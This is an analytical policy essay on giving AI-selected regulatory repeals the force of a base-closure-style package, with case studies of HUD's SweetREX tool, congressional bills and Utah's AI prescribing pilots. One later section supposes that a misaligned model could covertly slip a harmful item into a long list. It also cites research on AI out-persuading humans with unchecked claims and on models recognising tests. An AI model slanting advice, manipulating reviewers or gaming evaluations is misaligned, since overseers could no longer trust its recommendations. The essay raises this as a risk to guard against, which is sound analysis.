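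Mayer published his argument in 1999, so he could not have fitted it to the later cases. He expected Congress to keep control of broad questions, and it did with Simpson-Bowles, the supercommittee's plan and the bills for fiscal and regulatory commissions. The record on narrow subjects is more mixed. The 2005 base closures took effect, but the veterans' commission never met and the government has been slow to sell federal buildings.

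## AI-written lists of regulations to repeal

Under the SCRUB Act, a commission would have chosen regulations for repeal, subject to a vote of Congress. In 2025 the Trump administration began using AI to choose such regulations. The resulting lists are AI policy recommendations, meaning proposed changes in law, rules or spending that an AI system mainly selected or wrote.

None of the leading examples has the legal force of a base-closure list, which took effect unless someone with authority stopped it. The closest is a tool at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), whose designers told staff to treat deletion as the default. Even with that tool, a regulation stayed in force until officials repealed it.

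### How SweetREX worked

In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to review all their regulations with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House team then led by Elon Musk. Another order required agencies to eliminate ten regulations for every new one, according to *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026). DOGE staff at HUD built an AI tool for this work and named it SweetREX after a colleague, Christopher Sweet, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*.

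Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes the administration's use of AI, obtained the instructions through public records requests. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* traces one copy to emails that Scott Langmack, a DOGE official at HUD, forwarded in late May and early June 2025. The released guides and slides, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, set out this process:

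1. **The model judged each section of a regulation.** It received the section's text, the statutes cited as authority for it and more than 8,000 words of instructions. It marked "YES" or "NO" for whether a statute required the section, explained its finding and recommended keeping the section, deleting it or deleting part of it.

2. **Policy staff responded in a spreadsheet.** For each section they chose to agree, disagree or exclude it from the process. They could exclude a section if, for example, the department was already changing it through another rule.

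3. **Staff reviewed individual clauses.** In sections that would stay, they could mark more clauses for deletion or rescue those the model had marked. One sample row, from an Agriculture Department regulation, puts brackets around a penalty for processors that knowingly sell more sugar than their quota allows.

4. **Staff recommended a legal procedure for the repeal.** The spreadsheet also had columns where the policy group and the lawyers could mark their reviews complete.

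5. **The software drafted the documents.** Lawyers were to edit them and send them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations.

6. **The software sorted public comments and drafted the final rule.** Lawyers were to choose which arguments to include, then edit and submit the result.

When DOGE made the slides, it had scheduled the comment tool for August 1, 2025, and the final-rule tool for September 1, so the last step was still only planned.

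DOGE told staff that they were "in full control" of which regulations stayed. But the guide treated the proposed deletions as "the default case" and made deleting a section easier than keeping one. Staff had to write three or four sentences explaining why a section was essential to keep one that the model had marked "NO", but only one sentence to delete one that it had marked "YES". A reviewer would have had to write at least 600 sentences to save 200 sections, but could have approved their deletion by choosing "agree" in each row. The guide allowed staff to ask for a substantial rewrite only "as a last resort".

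The guide gave no rule for rows that staff left blank. It said the software ignored the columns for completed reviews, which only helped staff keep track, so the lawyers who submitted the spreadsheet and edited the drafts had to make sure someone had checked each deletion. By June 2025, HUD's legal office had lost 39 percent of its staff, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026). The guide said DOGE would discuss staff objections with lawyers "at times", when lawyers were available.

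### What the model had to decide

The model first had to decide whether a statute required a section, which is a much stricter test than whether a statute allowed it. Suppose Congress tells a department to make subsidized apartments safe and leaves the details to it. A regulation requiring a smoke alarm in every bedroom would be lawful, but the statute would not require it. A strict reader would mark it "NO", and staff would then have to argue for keeping it. Congress often leaves details to agencies, so it is not surprising that DOGE expected to find half of all regulations unnecessary.

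The model also applied nine criteria. Four concerned legal authority, such as whether a regulation went beyond the best reading of its statute. DOGE based these partly on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Another criterion covered regulations that merely repeated a statute, and another covered regulations that treated people differently by race.

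The remaining three criteria required the model to make policy judgments about whether a regulation's private costs appeared to outweigh its public benefits, whether it held back innovation or economic development, and whether it placed undue burdens on businesses. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that an AI could not make reasoned judgments even about the legal criteria, because *Loper Bright* describes only vaguely how Congress may delegate power. Better models may well overcome that difficulty, but even an accurate reading of a statute cannot settle what gain in a tenant's safety justifies a given cost to a landlord.

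Another person familiar with the documents warned that AI tools tend to give users the answer they seem to want. The instructions made clear which answer was preferred, and DOGE also advertised the tool as a way for agencies to meet the ten-for-one target. A model with these instructions might recommend too many deletions even if it made no mistakes about the law.

### What happened if no one acted

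Deletion was the default in the spreadsheet, but if HUD's staff had ignored it, every regulation listed would have stayed in force. The law normally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed repeal, take public comments and issue a final rule.

The guide offered two faster procedures. An interim final rule takes effect when the agency publishes it, and the public comments afterward. A direct final rule takes effect on a set date unless the agency receives significant objections. The guide recommended direct final rules for routine deletions unlikely to meet opposition.

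A repeal issued as a direct final rule takes effect if the public doesn't object, much as a closure list took effect if Congress didn't act. But the agency must first adopt the repeal and publish it under its own name. A single serious objection can then send the repeal back to the ordinary procedure, whereas opponents of a closure list needed a majority in both houses, and probably two-thirds to override a veto.

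In October 2025 Jeffrey Clark, who then led the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, urged agencies to skip public comment when repealing regulations that were unlawful on their face, according to Dobkin and colleagues. He also promised to review such repeals within 14 days, down from a maximum of 120. An agency could try to justify this faster route by citing an AI finding that a regulation lacked legal authority, though a court could reject the finding. Nicholas Bagley, an administrative law expert at the University of Michigan, told the Washington Post that the administration's efforts to avoid the usual legal requirements generally "don't stick".

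### DOGE's plans and the results

The Washington Post obtained DOGE slides dated July 1, 2025, and Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* reprints long passages from the Post's report. DOGE planned to review about 200,000 federal regulations, eliminate about 100,000 and finish by January 20, 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's second inauguration. According to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), officials also planned to have the AI tool write new federal statutes.

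DOGE reported in the slides that the tool had completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in less than two weeks. Three HUD employees confirmed that an AI tool had reviewed hundreds, and perhaps more than 1,000, lines of regulations. DOGE also claimed that the tool had written all deregulatory proposals at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

The slides counted decisions about sections, some of which may have been decisions to keep a section, but The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* reported that DOGE had deleted more than 1,000 regulations. DOGE also did not show that the decisions were right. A HUD employee told the Post that the tool had wrongly concluded in several places that a regulation went beyond its statute, but the employee did not give an error rate, so it is unclear how common such errors were.

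Agencies could probably have finished the review by DOGE's deadline. At HUD's reported pace, about 13 departments working at once could have reviewed 200,000 sections between July and January. Repealing half of them would have been much harder. Federal agencies issued 2,441 regulations of all kinds in 2025. Even if every one had been a repeal, each would have had to remove about 41 sections to reach 100,000.

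DOGE expected AI to speed up the later stages too. It estimated that the tool would cut the time to analyze and answer more than 100,000 public comments from 10 hours to about 12 minutes. The former Labor Department official called DOGE's assumptions "wildly incorrect", because staff often needed weeks even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly. If the official is right, AI might save more time than DOGE estimated, but staff would need much more time to check its work.

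The January 2026 deadline passed, and there appears to be no public count of regulations the government repealed because of the tool. A source who reviewed the documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the *Federal Register*, where agencies publish their rules, showed whether HUD had repealed anything on the tool's advice. HUD's public inventory of its AI systems did not list SweetREX. DOGE also faded, and the federal personnel office took over much of its work, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Briefly's *DOGE may be dead, but its deregulatory housing agenda lives on*.

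The evidence of AI-assisted repeals is better at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Democracy Forward reports that the department released records confirming that it used AI to repeal guidance documents. Guidance explains how an agency interprets or applies the law, and the agency can usually withdraw it without the procedure needed to repeal a regulation. These repeals therefore do not show that AI can produce regulatory repeals that survive in court.

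### Who answers for a repeal

HUD would be legally responsible for any repeal, whether or not AI had suggested it. Someone harmed by the change could sue, and HUD would have to defend its reasons. DOGE told staff that the AI tool's findings would "protect you in court". *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites lawyers who argue that courts may instead require an agency to explain how it prompted an AI tool and how staff checked the answers.

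HUD has resisted revealing this, withholding more than 100 documents on its use of AI to select regulations and claiming that AI prompts were part of its confidential deliberations. Harper, who studies government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, found no apparent precedent for that claim. WIRED's *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won’t Say How* reported in July 2026 that HUD had relied partly on a privilege that does not exist. HUD may have a case for particular documents, because agencies can legally withhold some records of staff deliberations. But a prompt that sets the standard for thousands of sections is more like the published criteria for closing bases than one employee's private advice.

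In the released slides, HUD removed the contents of one titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance". The public can see the nine criteria but not how strong a justification a regulation needed to survive them.

### The bills to require an AI review every year

Two Republican bills would make AI review of regulations a permanent part of federal law. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio introduced S. 1110 in March 2025, and Representative Blake Moore of Utah introduced a companion bill, H.R. 7226, on January 22, 2026. Husted's *Husted introduces bill leveraging AI to increase efficiency within federal code* (2025) notes that the Code of Federal Regulations grew from about 10,000 pages in 1950 to more than 180,000.

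The U.S. House of Representatives' *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act* (H.R. 7226, 2026) would have the White House budget office use AI to look for redundant and outdated regulations. The bill defines a redundant regulation as one that duplicates or overlaps with another, so that removing it would lose nothing essential. An outdated regulation is one that no longer applies or can't be enforced because newer laws, rules or technology have overtaken it. These definitions are much narrower than SweetREX's criteria, and neither requires the AI to weigh costs against benefits.

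The agency that issued a flagged regulation would have 30 days to decide whether the AI was right. Within another 30 days, the agency would have to repeal the regulation if its staff found it redundant, or update or repeal it if they found it outdated. The agency would not have to take public comments, but it would have to publish each staff decision immediately with a brief explanation.

The bill therefore requires a human decision to repeal a regulation. The agency would have to act only after staff agreed with the AI. If staff missed the first deadline, the regulation would stay in force.

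The deadlines could still make that human decision superficial. If the first review flagged 2 percent of the 200,000 regulations DOGE counted, agencies would have to decide on 4,000 within 30 days. The bill does not specify who must review them or how carefully, so a junior employee who agreed with the AI after a quick reading could commit the agency to a repeal.

The bill makes staff decisions final but does not define what that means. People harmed by a repeal could probably still sue, because the bill sets aside the legal requirements for making rules but not those for court review. It is less clear whether a decision to keep a regulation would protect it when the AI reviewed the code again the next year.

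Husted says that the AI would not "make automatic cuts" and that agency experts would decide. He also hopes a yearly review would stop the code from growing and shrinking as power changes hands. That would depend on both parties trusting the process, but the seven senators listed as supporters in FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* are all Republicans, as are both House sponsors.

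Skerry opposes any use of AI to review existing regulations, because AI can invent information and misread the law. In her memo, she criticizes another bill, H.R. 67, for encouraging agencies to weaken rules instead of strengthening them. The same objection applies to H.R. 7226, which would have AI look for regulations to remove or update but not for gaps in protection. Skerry also argues that checking an AI's work can take longer than having experts do the work themselves. That seems likely for a complicated safety rule, but much less likely when the AI has flagged two identical paragraphs or a reference to a repealed law. In 2023, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, supported a narrower use of algorithms, recommending practices for using them to find redundant rules, typographical errors and wrong cross-references.

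The House sent H.R. 7226 to its Judiciary and Oversight committees on the day Moore introduced it. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will expire if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

### Ohio's code and a House budget plan

Husted, a former lieutenant governor of Ohio, based his bill on the state's use of AI to find outdated, conflicting or redundant text in its code. He said in 2025 that Ohio was on its way to cutting 5 million of the code's 17 million words. He estimated that this would save $44 million and 58,000 hours of work over a decade.

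The word count was still partly a forecast. A sponsor estimated the savings at about $4.4 million and 5,800 hours a year, roughly the working time of three full-time employees. That is about $760 an hour, so most of the financial savings must come from something other than that labor. The number of words removed is also a poor measure of whether the changes helped, because a long passage may have had no effect for years before it was repealed, and thousands of people may be protected by one short sentence.

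In Ohio, the AI flags text for experts to review, and the text stays in place until authorized state officials change it. Those officials are therefore accountable for each change.

The House example involves spending and taxes instead of regulations. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, released a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts that it had prepared with the help of AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), the group built the tool to search documents and write legislation that complied with the Senate's Byrd Rule, which requires each provision of a reconciliation bill to affect the budget. Reconciliation bills are budget bills that the Senate can pass by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate.

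The tool could help members write provisions that comply with the Byrd Rule and so lower the number of votes their proposals need. But Congress would still have to enact the proposals through an ordinary bill, which members could try to amend, and senators could challenge any provision that broke the rule. If Congress did nothing, current spending and tax law would continue.

### Comparison with base closure

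| Process | Who writes the list | Who can change one item | What happens if no one acts | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base closure after 1990 | The Pentagon proposes a list and a commission revises it | The commission | Once the president approves the list, the bases close unless Congress rejects it | The commissioners, the president and Congress |
| SweetREX at HUD | An AI model following DOGE's instructions | HUD's policy staff and lawyers | The regulation stays, unless HUD has already published a faster type of repeal | HUD |
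| H.R. 7226 and S. 1110 | An AI system chosen by the White House budget office | Staff at the agency that issued the regulation | The regulation stays | The agency |
| Ohio's code review | An AI tool that flags text for experts | State experts and officials | The text stays | State officials |
| House budget tool | The Republican Study Committee, with AI | Members of Congress | Current law stays | Members who vote for the bill |

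None of the AI processes requires officials to accept or reject the whole list. A HUD lawyer who found that the model had misread a statute could save that one regulation and keep the rest of the list, whereas Congress could not save one wrongly chosen base without rejecting the whole list. But an industry or advocacy group can also lobby an agency over one regulation at a time, much as towns once defended their bases.

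The base-closure process was also more open, because the Pentagon published its criteria before it chose any bases. HUD's staff were using the deletion spreadsheets by mid-2025, but the public did not see the nine criteria until the spring of 2026. H.R. 7226 would require an agency to explain each decision and the AI to meet federal transparency standards, but it would not expressly require the government to publish its instructions to the AI.

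## Whether AI recommendations should take effect as a package

An AI-written list of repeals has no legal force of its own, but Congress could give it that force by passing a law like the 1990 Act. Under such a law, once the president approved the list, officials would have to carry out every item unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days.

The argument for such a law is that a few people with a lot to lose can defeat a sound proposal, which is how surplus bases stayed open. AI can find sound proposals much faster than Congress can hold hearings on them. If each proposal needs its own bill, its opponents can stall it in committee. If the list took effect by default, they couldn't block it by delaying, and the package rule would stop them from bargaining to remove the items they oppose.

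That argument depends on five premises:

1. Members of Congress agree on the goal.
2. The AI's advice is sound.
3. People can find serious errors before they do lasting harm.
4. Members trust whoever wrote the list.
5. Someone remains answerable for the result.

### Agreement on the goal

Proposals that members agree on often need no special procedure. H.R. 7226 mainly targets identical regulations, which have few defenders, so an agency can usually repeal one with little opposition. A regulation with determined defenders usually protects someone, and the parties tend to disagree about whether the protection is worth its cost. Surplus bases were an exception to this pattern, and half-empty federal offices may be another, but most of the regulations DOGE wanted to delete fit it.

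Carrying out a list has usually taken longer than writing it. The 2005 commission wrote its report in less than four months, but the closures took six years, and sales of federal buildings have stalled mostly after approval. AI would probably help more by examining programs that no commission has had time to study than by producing lists sooner.

### What a 1 percent error rate does to a list

Skerry compares AI to a smartphone's predictive text, which guesses the next word. The comparison describes how a language model produces text but not how often its advice is right. Her better argument is that fluent, factual-sounding text may give federal workers "unwarranted confidence" in false information.

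Suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake in 1 percent of its recommendations, such as deleting a rule that a statute requires, and that mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that a package of n recommendations contains no serious mistakes is then 0.99ⁿ.

| Items on the list | Chance of at least one serious fault | Average number of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 33, the major closures the Pentagon proposed in 2005 | 28% | 0.3 |
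| 190, all the Pentagon's recommendations in 2005 | 85% | 1.9 |
| 1,083, the sections DOGE counted at HUD | 99.998% | 10.8 |

The error rate would have to fall to about one item in 1,600 for the longest list to have a 50% chance of containing no faults.

People make mistakes too. GAO found that, of the 182 recommendations in the 2005 round, 45 more would lose money than the commission had expected. An AI system that was wrong 1 percent of the time might easily do better, so its error rate alone is a weak reason to reject its advice.

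The package rule makes the errors much more harmful. Suppose reviewers find all 11 faulty items in a list of 1,083. If they can strike single items, they can remove those 11 and keep the 1,072 sound ones. Under the package rule, Congress must accept the faulty items or reject the whole list. If each sound item does one unit of good, the list is worth accepting unless the faulty items do more than about 97 units of harm each. Members could therefore sensibly vote to pass a repeal they knew was dangerous.

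BRAC had the same drawback on a smaller scale, but it prevented bargaining over single bases. A list of duplicate rules that nobody wants to defend would prompt little bargaining, so Congress would give up the power to correct mistakes and get almost nothing in return.

### Errors with a shared cause

The assumption that mistakes are independent is probably wrong for AI. One model reads every section under the same instructions, so a badly worded criterion or a misreading of a court decision will affect many items.

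Suppose instead that the instructions have a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that spoils one item in ten, and that the model otherwise makes no serious mistakes. The average error rate is still 1 percent, but a list of 33 now has only about a 10 percent chance of containing a fault, down from 28 percent. If the instructions are flawed, however, a list of 33 will have about three faults, and a list of 1,083 will have about 108 instead of 11.

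When errors share a cause, a good record is less reassuring. In this example, nine systems out of ten would produce faultless lists indefinitely, and the tenth would go badly wrong, perhaps only when it reached a subject where the flaw mattered. Shared causes also make a second AI less useful as a check on the first, because if both models misread the same kind of statute, the second will approve the first one's mistakes.

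On the other hand, when errors share a cause, finding one makes the others easier to trace. Reviewers who discover a wrongly deleted safety rule can search for other items that rest on the same misreading, correct them and keep the roughly 975 sound ones. A package rule would instead make them accept or reject the whole list. That would do no extra harm only if nobody could tell which items the flaw had affected, since rejecting the whole list would then be the safest course anyway.

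Human authors can make the same kind of error, as the Pentagon did in 2005 when it counted military pay as savings in many of its recommendations.

### Whether reviewers would catch the errors

The answer depends partly on staffing. If a lawyer needs half a day to check one section properly, a list of 1,083 sections takes about 540 working days, and 17 lawyers could finish it within the 45 days that Congress had to reject a closure list. The 100,000 deletions that DOGE hoped for would take more than 1,500 lawyers. Even careful reviewers who caught 90 percent of the faults in the shorter list would miss about one on average. Other faults appear only after a change takes effect, as when the Arctic test center's headquarters moved away from its range.

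Outsiders can help check recommendations, as towns did when they examined the Pentagon's reasoning about their own bases. For regulations, the public can do this by submitting comments, but agencies may be using AI to handle those too. Skerry cites a complaint in which the National Student Legal Defense Network says the Education Department appears to have used AI to review and answer comments. If the same model wrote a list and sorted the objections to it, one flaw could both put a mistake in the list and cause the model to dismiss objections to that mistake.

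Reviewers would also have to judge the AI's explanations of its own recommendations, and recent experiments suggest that people do this badly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. A comparison group had a neutral chat instead. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

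| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the proposals themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

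The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. The AI in these experiments had instructions to persuade. A lawyer with the statute at hand should also be better at spotting false claims than a survey participant in a 14-minute chat. But an official who must approve hundreds of items by a deadline will resemble those participants more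 than the designers of a review process would want.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This decline would be somewhat reassuring if Congress had a year to reconsider, but under a 45-day deadline an argument only has to keep members persuaded for a few weeks.

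### Whether members could trust the author

Members of Congress could question BRAC commissioners in person and knew which states they came from. An AI system's goals are harder to examine. The system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and researchers have no reliable way to rule this out.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), the AI company Anthropic claimed that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also acknowledged that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed, which would make their good behavior in tests less informative.

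METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

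The review concerned catastrophes, so it does not show that a model would slant a list of regulations. But it gives little support to the case for a package, which assumes a very capable adviser, because the reviewers' reassurance rested on the models not being capable enough to do great damage. Slanting a list would also require much less of a model than causing a catastrophe. It would need to include only one harmful item among hundreds of useful ones, since people voting on the whole list would have to accept that item to get the rest.

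Better evidence might settle the matter, but the methods for producing it are immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests. The public also sees only part of what evaluators see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company wanted to keep the information from other AI developers, which is a reasonable aim for a business. A town that lost a base in 1995 could read the Pentagon's documents, but people who lost a protection because of an AI's advice might have no comparable right.

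AI developers have political interests. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill on AI regulation from Anthropic that would have overridden a good deal of state law. To reduce the effect of one developer's bias, Congress could ask several competing companies' models for lists and use only the items on which they agreed. This would not correct a bias in the instructions that all the models received.

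### Who would answer for the list

If an AI list closed a clinic or ended a protection, voters would need someone to hold responsible. In the Zurich experiment on shifting blame, leaving an unfair choice to a die protected players from blame much less than handing it to another person. If voters see an AI as more like a die, members of Congress who relied on it would keep much of the blame. They would be more accountable than they were for base closures, but also less willing to pass the law. If voters see it as more like a person, much of the blame would fall on a system that nobody can vote out, sue or call to a hearing.

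Utah has tried to solve this by putting a person's name on each decision. In 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the renewals as routine and based on guidelines. According to Drug Topics (2026), a Doctronic physician remains the listed prescriber even in the later phases, when the AI decides independently. The company has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for any problems.

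The arrangement works better for prescriptions than it would for policy. A patient who receives the wrong drug knows they were harmed and whom to sue, but a tenant whose building has no smoke alarm because an agency repealed a rule may never learn why. Under a law like the 1990 Act, the courts might also decline to review the list. Signing can also become a formality. A physician who checks one renewal in ten is legally responsible for nine they haven't seen, and an official who signed for 1,083 repeals would be in a similar position.

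### Designs that repair the weak premises

Congress could change the design in several ways, and it could combine most of them.

| Design | Premises it strengthens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A human commission adopts or edits the AI's list | Errors found in time, trust, someone answerable | More time and staff |
| Small packages of one kind | Agreement on the goal, errors found in time | More votes, with less at stake in each |
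| Removal of single items by a supermajority | Errors found in time | Some vote trading returns |
| Reversible measures that expire | Errors found in time | Opponents benefit from delay again at the expiry date |
| Default force earned in stages | Sound advice, trust | Slow, and results may not carry over to new tasks |
| Nothing takes effect until Congress approves it | Trust, someone answerable | Opponents can stall sound changes |

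The arrangement closest to BRAC would have the AI propose a list, as the Pentagon did, and a commission that could edit it. Commissioners would sign the list, explain it in public and answer for it. They might also approve too many of the AI's recommendations. The base-closure commissions accepted most of what the Pentagon proposed, and nobody knows how often they did so because they agreed rather than because they lacked time.

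A new commission could test how well its staff catch errors by planting known ones in the list before they review it. If the staff caught 60 out of 100, the commission could expect about 40 percent of similar real errors to get through. It could also have analysts judge a random sample of items before seeing the AI's answers. Finally, it could limit the length of the AI's explanations, since the AI in the persuasion experiments lost its advantage when it had to write at human length and speed.

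Smaller packages limit how many sound items are lost when one mistake leads Congress to reject a package. Suppose Congress divided the 1,083 items into 33 lists of about 33 each. If errors were independent, about nine lists would contain a fault. Rejecting those nine would discard roughly 290 sound items, compared with 1,072 if Congress rejected a single package containing everything. If each list covered one subject, members could also judge whether they agreed on its goal. But each list would be worth less to members with no stake in it, so they would have less reason to refuse a colleague who asked them to reject it.

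Congress could also let members strike a single item if two-thirds of each house agreed. That threshold would discourage the old practice of trading votes to save bases. To save a base that costs taxpayers $100 million a year and is worth $60 million to its district, its representative would need the votes of 289 other House members, whose districts would together give up about $66 million in savings. The host district could not compensate them all and still gain. A motion to strike an obvious mistake might pass easily, because few members would gain from keeping it. The rule would work less well for an error that hurt only a small group with little support in Congress.

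Under *Chadha*, Congress would have to strike the item by a joint resolution sent to the president, which complicates this design. Each house can also change its own rules, so the two-thirds requirement would last only as long as a majority in each house chose to keep it.

Expiry dates help with errors that appear only in practice. An agency could suspend a regulation for three years and compare the results with the AI's predictions. The old rule would then return unless someone acted, so its supporters could just wait, and a sound change would face the delays that the default was supposed to overcome. Some measures also can't be usefully reversed. The Army could hardly reopen a base after a developer had built houses on it, and landlords who built without smoke alarms during a suspension would have to install them later at greater cost.

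### Utah's staged approach

Utah's pilots show how a state could gradually let an AI system's decisions take effect by default. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, a physician must review and verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before Doctronic's system can prescribe in that class by itself. Reviewers then check a random sample of about 10 percent of renewals. The agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) runs for 12 months, so the permission lapses unless the state renews it.

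In October 2026 the state went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions, but only for topical acne treatments and for one year (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

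A review of 250 cases provides useful but limited evidence of an AI system's reliability. A system with a 1 percent rate of serious error would have an 8 percent chance of making none in 250 cases and a 37 percent chance of making none in 100. Sampling decisions afterward provides weaker evidence. If the system made ten serious errors in 1,000 renewals, a reviewer who checked 100 at random would have about a one in three chance of missing all ten.

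The pilots have also met resistance from the profession that normally makes these decisions. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called in a letter for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's program, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The subtitle of *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". A good safety record may eventually persuade such critics, but their objections suggest that a staged design needs the confidence of outside experts from the start.

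Prescriptions suit this approach because there are many of them, they resemble one another, and a physician can often judge one the same day. Regulations vary much more. If an AI system correctly identified 250 duplicate rules, that would show it could find duplicates, but it would be almost no evidence of whether the system could weigh the costs of a safety standard. Evidence about those decisions might take ten years to arrive, and by then the government would be using a different model. Staged defaults are therefore most promising for narrow clerical work, such as removing references to repealed laws.

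### The opposite default

Congress could instead require its own approval in advance. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) proposes this for the government's most easily abused uses of AI. Congress would name the protected uses, which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. A statute would forbid agencies to use AI for them without specific permission, and federal employees who willfully broke the rule could face civil and criminal penalties.

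To get permission, the president would send Congress a detailed plan covering the system, its test results, its safeguards and the people allowed to operate it. Congress could amend the plan before voting on it as an ordinary bill. It could add an expiry date, require reports, let the agency fix security problems without a new vote, and expand the permitted uses as Congress grew more confident. O'Keefe would exempt testing from the start, and many narrow AI systems, so that agencies would have something specific to propose.

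His main reason is that human employees restrain a president. They have consciences, reputations and a fear of prosecution, and thousands of them would have to cooperate in a serious abuse. A few AI systems could do the work of whole departments without those hesitations. He therefore thinks Congress should examine them about as closely as the Senate examines a nominee to run a department.

O'Keefe's plan concerns which AI systems the government may use, but the same default could apply to the policies that AI recommends. Under that default, members of Congress would have to vote for a list of recommendations before it took effect, so voters would know whom to hold responsible. Members would not have to trust the list's author in advance, because they could amend anything they doubted. O'Keefe wants Congress to have its own AI research office, with separate staff for the majority and the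 minority, so that neither party would depend on the executive branch for its facts.

The obvious objection is that opponents could stall a sound AI recommendation, as they once stalled base closures. He concedes that such gridlock is a reasonable concern. The risk is probably worth accepting for police surveillance or prosecutions, where a bad system could do harm that no later vote would undo, but it is harder to justify for decisions about an empty office building.

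Congress could reduce the delay by guaranteeing a prompt vote, as it does for trade agreements, while still requiring a majority to approve the list. If it also barred amendments, members would again be unable to remove a single bad item, but the list would still need their votes. Either house could later suspend its guarantee of a prompt vote, as the House did for the Colombia trade agreement.
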